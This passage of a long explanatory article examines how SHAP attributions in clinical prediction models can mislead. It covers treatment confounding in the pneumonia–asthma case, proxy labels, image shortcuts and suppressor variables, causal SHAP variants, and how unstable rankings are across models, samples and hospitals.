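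As a made-up example of this pattern, suppose 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma. All patients with asthma go to intensive care, and 5% of them die. The other patients get ordinary care, and 11% of them die. The average risk is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 11% = 10.4%. A model whose only input is asthma predicts a 5% risk for a patient with asthma, so asthma gets a SHAP value of 5 − 10.4 = −5.4 percentage points. Suppose also that 20% of the patients with asthma would die without intensive care, and that they are otherwise like the rest.

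| Question about a patient with asthma | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| How far does asthma move the prediction from the average? (SHAP value) | 5% against 10.4% | −5.4 points |
| What does intensive care do for this patient? | 5% against 20% | −15 points |
| What would asthma do to the risk under ordinary care? | 20% against 11% | +9 points |

The SHAP value is faithful to the model, and the model is accurate for patients who get the usual care. With only one input, interventional and conditional SHAP also agree. But a doctor who takes the bar to mean that asthma protects the patient has the sign of asthma's effect wrong when deciding whether this patient can do without intensive care.

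The error could cause deaths. Suppose a hospital admits patients with a predicted risk above 8% and sends the others home. It would admit everyone except the patients with asthma. Among 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 have asthma, and deaths among them would rise from 5 to 20. A doctor who makes the decision personally could make the same mistake by treating the −5.4 as a reason not to worry.

According to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), the model predicts survival with the usual inpatient care, while the doctor wants to know about survival at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two would be similar for low-risk patients. The project's logistic regression, a much simpler method, learnt the same thing about asthma, so later authors seem to have been wrong to blame machine learning for picking up subtle patterns without their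 context.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still kept them out of the planned clinical trial because, although they could have corrected the asthma problem, they could not see what else the networks had learnt. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The case is evidence of a danger that people noticed in time, but it can't be used to estimate how often patients are harmed this way.

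Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model again gave asthma a negative score. It also gave negative scores to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Patients whose urea result was 0 also got a lower predicted risk. The database used 0 when nobody had done the test or staff assumed the result was normal, so this score probably reflected the doctors' impression that the patient looked well.

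Similar effects of good care appear in newer data. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) used additive models, in which each input has its own risk curve. It did not use SHAP, but a SHAP chart would show the same patterns, because an input's interventional SHAP value in such a model is the height of its curve relative to the curve's average, on the log-odds scale where the model adds its terms. In pneumonia data from 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s, asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death after adjustment for the other inputs. This effect is much smaller than the one in the made-up example but has the same sign.

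In more recent intensive care records from one US hospital, the risk of death was highest for patients with a creatinine of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that, although a higher creatinine means worse kidney function. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL, which probably explains the fall. Patients with a dangerously high sodium (above 155 mEq/L) also died less often than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Lengerich and colleagues warn that a system built on such data could give these patients lower priority, or even treat a high creatinine as a target. Their evidence that treatment causes these drops in risk is observational, and they call for prospective studies.

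### Labels, proxies and shortcuts

A model can also be biased because its label, the outcome it learns to predict, is a poor substitute for what its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was each patient's medical costs in the following year.

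The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients therefore had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

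The study did not use SHAP. If it had, the chart would have had no bar for race, because the program did not use race as an input. For a sick patient with low past spending, the chart would have correctly shown past spending lowering the score. A nurse could easily take this to mean that the patient needed little help. SHAP divides the predicted cost among the inputs, so it does not show the difference between cost and need.

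Leaving out race also did not remove the information correlated with it. Black patients in the study had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, so a model with those inputs can partly reconstruct race. These inputs can also be proxies for income, because poorer patients may lack the transport, time off work or child care they need to get to appointments. If a SHAP bar shows that few specialist visits lowered the predicted risk, the patient could be healthy or unable to get to a specialist.

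An auditor could add race as an input that the model does not use and compute conditional SHAP values, which would give race some credit. But part of that credit would come through diagnoses such as diabetes, which was more common among the Black patients and is a legitimate reason to offer help. The SHAP value for race would not separate this part from the effect of unequal access to care.

In medical images, the corresponding problem is a shortcut, a feature that happens to occur with the diagnosis in the training data. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks beside skin lesions, the patient's position in COVID-19 X-rays, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain detects patients who are already being treated. In the paper's experiments, performance fell when images with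 drains were left out of the test, and a missed diagnosis matters most for patients without a drain.

### Suppressor variables

A bar can have a misleading sign even when the label is right and the model uses each input sensibly. A suppressor variable is an input that helps a model by correcting another input. In the breakfast example from *cc-Shapley*, by Martin and Haufe, a patient eats before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

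glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10. In the simulated population, 15% of people have diabetes, and carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Breakfast does not affect whether someone has diabetes.

Consider a patient with a glucose of 140 after a large breakfast with a carbohydrate value of 100. Bayes' rule gives the probability of diabetes for each amount of information:

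- With neither value, or with only the breakfast, it is 15%.
- With only the glucose, it is 61%.
- With both, it is 2%, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading.

Breakfast changes the prediction by 0 percentage points if it is added first and by −59 if it is added second, so its conditional SHAP value is the average, about −30. Glucose changes the prediction by +46 points if it is added first and by −13 if it is added second, so its value is about +17. The two values sum to −13 points, which is the change in the prediction from 15% to 2%.

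Interventional SHAP also gives this breakfast a negative value, because the best model for these data gives carbohydrates a negative weight.

Statisticians call glucose a collider here because breakfast and diabetes both affect it. The two causes are independent, but once a doctor knows the glucose reading, evidence for one is evidence against the other. The same can happen with more familiar risk factors. Martin and Haufe simulated patients whose body mass index was positively associated with type 2 diabetes, but when the model was also given their blood glucose and long-term average blood sugar, a high body mass index got negative SHAP values. A doctor who took them at face value might see no reason to discuss weight with the patient.

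The chart does not distinguish a suppressor from a factor that really lowers the risk. To tell them apart, the reader must know what causes what.

### How explanations have exposed biases

The argument for attributions is that they have helped people find biases, which can't be corrected until someone finds them. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to see what they relied on. The 408 images of patients with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific publications, while the 112,120 images without it came from a single US hospital. A model could therefore use any systematic difference between the two sources to identify the COVID-19 images.

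The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps, which are attributions drawn over an image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between the two sources.

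A highlighted area only suggests what the models rely on, so the researchers tested it by altering the images. They swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker from the COVID-19 image and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the patient's collarbone to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models relied on how patients were positioned.

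This is strong evidence that attributions can help find a bias, especially because the swap experiment did not depend on the maps being right. The asthma case supports the same argument, because someone could read the rule and doctors could explain it. In an additive model, a developer can also correct the error directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows an edit that removes the effect of asthma from a pneumonia model, so that patients with asthma get an average risk. The paper calls this conservative, since their true risk without special care is arguably higher.

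However, DeGrave and colleagues had thousands of images, so they could notice that the maps kept highlighting the same irrelevant areas. They could also run the models on another hospital's patients, or alter an image and run the model again. A clinician with one patient sees only one image and one map. If the map highlights the lungs, it looks reassuring, even if the marker also influenced the score. If it highlights the marker, the clinician may well become suspicious, but cannot tell whether this is a quirk of one image or the main thing the model has learnt.

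Testing a model on data from other hospitals does not reveal every bias either. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both sets of images. If either is also correlated with COVID-19 at the new hospitals, a model can use it as a shortcut and still pass the test. If all hospitals send asthmatic patients to intensive care, a developer who checks only accuracy will also miss the asthma error, because the model will predict deaths accurately at every hospital. More cost data from other hospitals would not have exposed the bias in the cost-based program. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the program's scores with patients' actual health instead of their costs.

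Clinicians have the advantage of knowing how their colleagues treat patients. The pneumonia researchers could see that the asthma rule was odd, but the doctors explained it. This suggests that clinicians can contribute most by reviewing a model's behaviour over many patients before a hospital adopts it. At the bedside, they are likely to notice a bias only when a SHAP bar looks wrong. Most doctors would question a bar showing that asthma lowers the risk of death, but they may not question one showing that low past spending lowers a "health risk" score. Experiments can test whether clinicians notice such biases in practice, as one in *JAMA* did with deliberately biased models.

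All of this assumes an honest developer, since it is also possible to build a model so that its explanations hide its bias.

### What causal versions of SHAP add

Several researchers have tried to correct the explanations by adding causal knowledge. Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, changes how the calculation treats the other inputs, which they call the context. Ordinary conditional values compare predictions for people who happen to have certain context values. cc-Shapley asks what would happen if someone set the context to those values, which cuts the context off from its usual causes. For an outcome Y, an input Xⱼ and a context S, each step in the Shapley formula becomes

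E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

where "do" means setting a value instead of observing it. In the breakfast example, setting the glucose to 140 by force makes it useless as evidence about either the meal or the disease. Breakfast therefore has no association with diabetes in any context, and its value is 0. Glucose keeps its value of about +17.

One drawback is that cc-Shapley values no longer have to add up to the prediction. This patient's risk is 13 points below the average, but the values total +17. A clinician who saw a single bar of +17 would expect a high-risk patient. The method also fits new models for each context to estimate how inputs relate to the outcome itself, so it does not audit the model a hospital has bought.

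The tests by Martin and Haufe support the narrower claim that the method removes false associations caused by colliders. They generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight inputs and measured how the apparent importance of one input changed when they took a second into account. Where the second input acted almost purely as a collider, observing it changed the importance of the first, but setting it correctly left that importance unchanged. In the simulated diabetes data, body mass index regained its positive values. In real measurements of eight proteins, the ordinary values for the protein PKC were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive, matching its association with the outcome when considered alone. The protein result is only suggestive because there is no independent record of the correct values.

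To use cc-Shapley, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and must assume that it omits no common causes. An algorithm could infer the graph from the data in the linear simulations, but experts would have to draw it for most clinical data. The method also fits two models for every combination of an input and a context. Unless someone finds a good approximation, the 22 inputs of the Sepsis ImmunoScore would require tens of millions of models.

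In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to replace the expert with a graph learnt from the data. They use the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the link if the two are independent given some of the others, and then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each directed link. Causal SHAP uses the graph to fill in unknown inputs with values that fit their causes. It then multiplies each input's contribution by that input's share of the total causal strength, and rescales the results so that they again add up to the prediction.

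The main test was a simulation in which smoking and stress both cause lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, while coffee itself is harmless. Kernel SHAP, a standard version, gave coffee a value of 1.95. Causal SHAP gave coffee 0.00, smoking 5.35 and stress 0.26. Ng and colleagues compared six methods with a "ground truth" of 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress, and Causal SHAP came closest. But they had calculated that ground truth by removing coffee from the inputs and applying ordinary SHAP. An analyst who already knows that coffee is harmless could do the same and would not need the new method.

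The results on real data are weaker. Ng and colleagues added inputs to a model in each method's order of importance and measured how well the model predicted as they did so. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP had an average AUC of 0.8594, against 0.8548 for Kernel SHAP. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 0.6271 and 0.6263. These gaps are much smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were about 0.015 to 0.03. A method can also score well on this test by finding inputs that predict the disease well, whether or not they cause it.

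The graph is the weak point, because the method assumes that the data contain every relevant variable, and hospital data rarely do. For example, how ill a patient looked to the admitting doctor affects both the treatment and the outcome but may not be in the record.

Causal SHAP can also hide the kind of bias that DeGrave and colleagues found. It always gives zero to an input with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on that input heavily, and the rescaling gives its share to the other inputs. For example, the style of an X-ray marker does not cause COVID-19. If marker style were an input in a table of data and the causal graph were correct, Causal SHAP would give it zero, and the developer would lose a clue that the model was biased.

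Neither cc-Shapley nor Causal SHAP gives the effect of a treatment, which is the difference between a patient's expected outcome with the treatment and without it. cc-Shapley sets the context but only observes the input it is explaining. In the breakfast example, glucose gets +17 because a high reading is evidence of diabetes, although lowering the reading would not remove the disease. A related method by Jung and colleagues also sets the explained input, and according to Martin and Haufe it finds no relevance for any input in this kind of problem. That result is correct for someone who wants to prevent diabetes by changing the inputs, but it does not help with diagnosis. Causal SHAP estimates causal strengths but uses them only as weights for dividing up a prediction.

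The asthma example shows how little this helps with a treatment decision. When asthma is the only input, cc-Shapley gives it −5.4 because there are no other inputs to set. Causal SHAP also gives −5.4, since a single input must account for the whole difference from the average. A perfect causal graph would not change the sign, because under the hospital's existing practice asthma lowers a patient's risk of death by getting the patient into intensive care. Its overall effect is −6 points, made up of +9 from the illness and −15 from the care.

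The doctor needs the −15, and estimating it requires knowing what happens to similar patients without intensive care. The made-up data include no such patients, so no method can recover the 20% figure from those data alone. A randomised trial could measure it, but withholding intensive care from asthmatic patients would usually be unethical. Developers often replace the missing comparison with an assumption. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that, for the cost-based program, finding the patients who would benefit most from extra help required estimates of individual treatment effects, but that the health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

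## Tests on data: how rankings change with the model, the sample and the hospital

Nobody knows the correct ranking of the inputs in real patient records, so researchers can only check whether different rankings agree. In a simulation, they know the correct ranking because they generate the data themselves. *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog Bank Underground, used such a simulation to test SHAP and three other methods.

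### A simulation with a known answer

Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so the weights gave the true ranking. In one dataset the inputs were independent. In the other, most correlations between inputs were weak (the median absolute correlation was about 0.20), but a few were strong. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls after shuffling an input's values. They repeated all of this 500 times.

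They used Spearman's correlation to compare the rankings with the true one for the top ten inputs. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. With independent inputs, every method scored close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative scores. In many runs, an input from the true top three dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no effect rose into the top ten.

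This is good evidence that a SHAP ranking can be a poor guide to what drives an outcome. Cickovic and Serafino also interpret it as evidence that SHAP misrepresents the model, but it supports that claim less strongly. Their true ranking describes the process that generated the data, and a model trained on correlated inputs may itself rely on the wrong ones. An accurate explanation of that model would then also differ from the true ranking. Comparing the SHAP ranking with the fitted weights of the linear regression would have helped to separate errors in the model from errors in SHAP's explanation of it.

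The simulation imitated economic data, but the mechanism isn't specific to finance. Medical records also combine many weak correlations with a few strong ones, such as the one between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The exact scores are less likely to carry over to medicine. Medical datasets often have hundreds of patients instead of 50,000, and their outcomes are often rare, which should make rankings less reliable. But many clinical models have fewer inputs, and one of them, often age, may be so important that its rank doesn't change.

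### The same people, four models

Salih and colleagues used data on 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from those who had not. They trained a decision tree, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, on the same ten inputs, and kept 20% of the people for testing. The four models had similar accuracy but different SHAP rankings. Body mass index ranked third in LightGBM, seventh in the support vector machine and last in the other two. Alcohol consumption and waist-to-hip ratio also changed rank between models.

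If body mass index ranked third in one model and last in two others, the models cannot have agreed on the top three inputs, contrary to what Salih and colleagues write. It is safer to conclude that a reader of the LightGBM chart would take body mass index for a leading predictor of heart attacks, while a reader of the logistic regression chart would ignore it.

They also used LIME to explain the models' predictions for one person. Alcohol consumption counted towards a prediction of a heart attack in two of the models and against it in the other two. Body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation counted towards it only in LightGBM.

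Most of the ten inputs were collinear, and Salih and colleagues point out that an input can get a low SHAP value despite a strong association with heart attacks, because a correlated input has already accounted for that association. This is plausible, but they did not vary the correlations while keeping everything else the same, so the study can't show how much of the reordering came from collinearity rather than other differences between the models. The reordering also doesn't mean that SHAP was wrong, since the models may rely on different inputs.

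Their advice to look at the order of the inputs instead of the size of the SHAP values is doubtful. In the decision tree, the last five inputs all had SHAP values close to zero, so their order means very little.

Salih and colleagues recommend two tools for collinear inputs. The Normalized Movement Rate (NMR) measures stability by repeatedly removing the top input, retraining the model and measuring how far the remaining inputs move in the ranking. A lower score means a more stable ranking. The Modified Index Position (MIP) uses the same kind of repeated removal to correct the ranking. They demonstrated both on a survey of 500 airline passengers, where LightGBM had the most stable ranking (NMR 0.23) and the decision tree the least stable (0.45). MIP moved one input from fifteenth place to fifth.

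In *Characterizing the Contribution of Dependent Features in XAI Methods*, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2025) tested MIP on several models that used nine measurements from heart MRI scans to tell men from women. They judged the corrected SHAP rankings by their biological plausibility and by comparison with principal component analysis, which summarises correlated measurements in a few combined ones. They concluded that the correction could give a more robust list than ordinary SHAP. However, neither comparison provides a true ranking, and plausibility is a risky standard because a biased model can have a plausible explanation. Like an average over retrained models, the corrected list no longer describes only the model that made the predictions.

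### Changing the comparison group

Different background data can reverse the sign of a SHAP value, as the lactate example showed. If a model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk for each year of age, the SHAP value for age in a 70-year-old patient is +5 points when the background data come from a hospital whose patients average 60, and −5 points when they come from one whose patients average 80.

The ranking over all patients can also differ between hospitals. Suppose lactate has a mean absolute SHAP value of 4 points at both hospitals. At the first, patients' ages differ from the average by a mean of 14 years, which gives age a value of 7 points and ranks it above lactate. At the second, nearly everyone is very old and the mean difference is only 4 years, so age has a value of 2 points and ranks below lactate. The change in ranking reflects a real difference between the two groups of patients,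 but a year of age adds the same risk at both hospitals.

In *The Dynamics of Explainability*, Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues used 297 heart disease records to measure how the background data affect SHAP rankings. They kept the model fixed and compared the standard SHAP ranking with those from three other backgrounds: an equal mix of patients the model classified as healthy and as ill, only patients with the same classification as the one being explained, and only patients with the opposite classification. The Kendall correlations with the standard ranking were between 0.67 and 0.69, so about one in six pairs of inputs changed order.

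One background can be better than another for a particular question. Pawar and colleagues checked how often the top three inputs were enough to determine a patient's classification, whatever the other values were. They were enough for 46% of patients when SHAP used the standard background, and for 86% when it used a background of oppositely classified patients. Some software compares patients with a single reference point instead of with real patients, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

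The choice of background patients matters much less when the candidate groups are alike. *RelShap* (2026) describes the difference between using the training data and the full dataset as negligible if both have the same distribution. Even then, the software usually draws only a sample of these patients, and a small sample adds noise.

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this noise in a neural network that predicted death in intensive care, using data from 44,918 admissions to a Boston hospital. They drew 100 different background samples of each size and recomputed the SHAP values each time. Going from 100 to 1,000 background patients cut the variance of age's SHAP values by more than 90%, but a strict score for whether neighbouring inputs kept their order, where 1 means no change, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. The ranking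 was most stable at the top and bottom and least stable in the middle, so the difference between, say, seventh and ninth place deserves little attention.

Rankings for a single person can be even noisier. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated SHAP runs on the same model and the same people in a consumer credit dataset. For one neural network, the top-ranked input differed in 43% of comparisons between runs with one sampling method and in 32% with another. The usual measure of distance between sets of SHAP values showed almost no difference between runs. When several inputs have nearly equal SHAP values, a tiny error can change which one ranks first.

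A change in one group of patients can also affect the explanation for a patient in another group. *VARSHAP* (2025) simulated two datasets that differed only in how the inputs related to the outcome in one distant group. For a patient outside that group, the prediction depended on the inputs in the same way in both datasets, but one input's SHAP value rose and another's became negative. This happens because the background data include patients very unlike the one whose prediction is being explained.

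### Small samples

Many clinical papers now test their rankings by bootstrapping, or drawing new samples of the same size from the original patients, with repeats allowed. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) studied 233 weight-loss surgery patients. Their neural network's top five inputs remained the top five in 70% of 200 resamples. A random forest's top five included four of the same inputs, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 (four shared inputs out of six in total).

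Other small studies report much better stability. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* trained its model on 165 children, and each of the top five inputs stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resamples. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, on lasting nerve pain after shingles, recalculated SHAP importance over 100 random splits of the data. The typical input's importance varied by 2.6% of its average, and age remained the most important input, with about a third of the total importance.

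The pneumonia study's listed steps include computing SHAP values for the chosen model in each resample, but not retraining the model. If the researchers didn't retrain it, the test shows only whether the ranking depends on which patients' predictions they explain, not whether a second training run would have produced a model that relied on different inputs.

Rankings are less stable across retrained models when inputs are near-duplicates. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined the separate models inside an ensemble trained on data from the Framingham heart study. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important inputs in one model and ranked at the bottom in some others. Caraker and colleagues found similar swaps in the breast cancer data between near-identical measurements whose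 rankings published studies had presented as stable.

These results don't conflict, because a dominant input like age can keep its rank even in a small study, while two versions of the same measurement can swap ranks in a much larger one. A paper that reports "stable SHAP rankings" should therefore show how stable each input's rank is, since an average over all inputs can hide the pairs that swap.

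### Missing values and rare outcomes

Software often replaces a missing test result with the median of the other patients' results. In a linear model, this gives the test a SHAP value near zero if the median is close to the background average. A clinician might take the short bar on the SHAP plot to mean that the patient's result was unremarkable, when nobody did the test.

Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, merged clinical records with a telephone survey that had no blood tests. As a result, 71.7% of the training rows were filled in with median values for glucose and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), the tests doctors use to diagnose diabetes. They report that this weakened both the predictions and the SHAP values for these tests. The merged model had an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.978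 for a model trained only on complete clinical records. They attribute the whole gap to the filled-in values, but the second model can score only people who had the tests, so the two AUCs also come from different groups of people.

The fact that staff did a test can be informative, whatever the result. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, several of the highest-ranked SHAP inputs were counts of how often staff had recorded something in the first six hours. A model that used only such counts reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the SOFA organ failure score. Staff probably check patients more often when they are worried about them. A hospital with automatic monitoring or different nursing routines would have different counts for equally ill patients, so a model from elsewhere could make wrong predictions there.

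Rare outcomes cause a related problem, because the training data may contain very few cases of the disease. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, predicted lung cancer from British primary care records in which about 0.6% of people had the disease. They built training sets of 13,460 people with different shares of cancer cases and trained three kinds of model on each. They then compared explanations for the same 100 test patients, using a model trained on equal numbers of people with and without cancer as the reference. When 0.6% of the training set had cancer, fewer than 10% of the top-ten inputs held the same position as in the reference, with either SHAP or LIME.

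This score counts only inputs that keep exactly the same rank. If the tenth input moves to first place and the others each move down one, agreement is zero, even though nine inputs are still in the same order. But randomly shuffling the ten inputs would give 10% agreement on average, so the result is very low. In one patient with cancer, smoking had a SHAP value of 0.16 in the balanced model and 0.05 in the other.

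Rai and colleagues attribute the change to imbalance, but the training set in which cancer was rarest had only 82 people with cancer, compared with 6,730 in the balanced one. Having so few cases could explain much of the difference. One of the models trained on 82 cases predicted an erratic relationship between age and lung cancer, which suggests that it had learnt noise. The original training data contained over 1.1 million people, including all 6,730 cancer cases, so a model trained on the full data would have shown the effect of rarity without the shortage of cases. The balanced model is also an imperfect standard, because it greatly overestimates how common lung cancer is.

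The base rate in the background data also affects SHAP values after the model is trained. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compared backgrounds in which 8.8% and 50% of intensive care patients had died. Adding more deaths normally raises the average prediction. If the average rose from 9% to 25%, the SHAP values of a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would sum to −5 points instead of +11, and the patient's chart could change from mostly risk-raising bars to mostly risk-lowering ones.

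### Between hospitals and over time

In *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined a model of two treatments for failing lungs. It estimates whether a patient is less likely to need a breathing tube if staff start with high-flow oxygen through the nose or with pressurised air, usually through a mask. The researchers used SHAP to rank the inputs behind the estimated difference between the treatments at two Californian hospitals. In San Diego, the leading inputs included blood clotting, time in hospital before intensive care and recent anaesthetics or painkillers. In Irvine, they were a change in the width of red blood cells, a kidney score and sodium.

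Lu and colleagues describe these as site-specific patterns. However, San Diego had 1,956 patient encounters and Irvine only 169, and they adjusted the model to Irvine using a quarter of those, about 42. The AUC for predicting a breathing tube was 0.82 in San Diego. In Irvine it was 0.63 before the adjustment and 0.73 after. The hospitals may well differ, but a model adjusted on about 42 encounters could produce a different ranking by chance. It would be premature for a doctor in Irvine to conclude that sodium should influence the choice of breathing support.

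The evidence for real differences is stronger in an older study of sudden kidney injury. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, trained a model on 153,821 hospital stays in one US health system and tested it in five others. Of the 38,920 variables in the first system's data, only 1,933 were available in all six. The AUC for moderate or severe injury within 48 hours ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 at the other sites. Retraining on local data improved predictions considerably, and at one site the AUC for any kidney injury rose from 0.71 to 0.83. They then compared which inputs mattered in the retrained models and attributed the loss of accuracy to differences in risk factors between populations. The improvement after retraining supports this explanation, because a model that had merely learnt local noise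 would not have predicted better.

Rankings can also remain fairly similar across cohorts. *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* (2026) compared the SHAP importance of 17 inputs in two cohorts and found a Spearman correlation of 0.865, which is high but still corresponds to a typical shift of two or three places per input. The importance of the five leading inputs rose and fell during the six hours before staff documented the problem, so a ranking for the whole period may not fit any particular hour.

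Changes in rank from year to year are harder to interpret because a hospital may admit older patients, start measuring lactate in everyone and retrain its model in the same year. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* treats stability over time as one test of a model's reliability, and also calculates each input's average rank over resamples and the standard deviation of that rank. The standard deviation gives a useful scale for comparing years. If resamples from a single year typically move an input by two places, a move from third to fifth the next year is no evidence of change.

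### SHAP against LIME and other methods

Measured agreement between SHAP and LIME varies widely:

- In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, both methods had the same top three: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age.
- In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, they shared between one and four of the top five inputs. The average was 4.0 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression.
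- In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), two versions of SHAP had the same top ten for cervical cancer, while LIME had one of the lowest overlaps with the other methods.
- In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which used eye-movement signals instead of patient records, the rank correlation was 0.83 for a random forest but only 0.24 for a single decision tree.

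Kishore and Navaneethan also compared SHAP with permutation importance. SHAP ranked high blood pressure first of 12 inputs, while permutation importance ranked it last. Their abstract gives a correlation of −0.46 between these two methods and 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, but their introduction gives 0.11 as the highest correlation between any two methods. None of the correlations in the abstract is statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence about how much the methods disagree in general.

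Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are correct. In the model that adds 0.5 points per year of age, a patient of exactly average age has a SHAP value of zero for age. A method that reports the local slope, as LIME broadly does, gives age a weight of 0.5. A clinician comparing the two charts would see age matter in only one of them.

LIME also adds its own noise because it relies on random variations of the patient's record. A different draw can give the same patient a different explanation, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP between repeated runs. But replacing exact ages with age bands changed SHAP's explanations 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, although part of this difference may come from how the two methods define their scores.

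Agreement between SHAP and LIME offers limited reassurance because both methods explain the same model. If the model has learnt that asthma protects against pneumonia, both can show this.

### Telling a real difference from noise

To find out why a ranking changed, an analyst has to change one thing at a time.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a changed ranking suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the SHAP calculation with a new random seed or a new sample of the same background | Model and patients | Error in the calculation |
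| Retrain on resamples from one hospital | Population and training method | Too few patients, or inputs that can stand in for each other |
| Run the same model on another hospital's patients, with the original background | Model and background | Different patients or ways of measuring |
| Retrain at the other hospital, then explain both models on the same patients and background | Patients, background and training method | A different relationship between inputs and outcome, if the change is larger than retraining within one hospital produces |

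The last comparison also needs equal sample sizes. For example, Lu and colleagues could draw many random sets of 169 encounters from San Diego, adjust the model on a quarter of each set, and record how much the ranking varied. If Irvine's ranking fell well outside that range, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. They could then check, as Song and colleagues did, whether the local model predicts better for new local patients.

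*Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes*, a review of models for a liver procedure, recommends reporting explanations alongside calibration (whether predicted risks match observed rates), uncertainty and performance in subgroups. These figures help a reader judge whether the model behind a ranking still works at a new hospital.

A ranking can pass all these checks and still be useless for a decision. In the study of weight-loss surgery, current use of diabetes tablets was among the neural network's top five inputs. Patients count as in remission only if they have stopped taking the tablets, so this input would probably rank highly at any hospital, but it would not help a surgeon decide whom to operate on. When Algeffari and colleagues removed the nine inputs most closely tied to the outcome, including this one, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.760.

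## Experiments on treatment decisions

A misleading SHAP chart does no harm if clinicians ignore it or notice that something is wrong. To find out whether explanations change treatment, researchers give clinicians patient cases, vary what the computer shows them, and record which treatments they choose. The most informative comparison is between advice with an explanation and the same advice without one. Some of the advice also has to be wrong, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether a chart helps clinicians separate good advice from bad or makes them follow all advice more readily.

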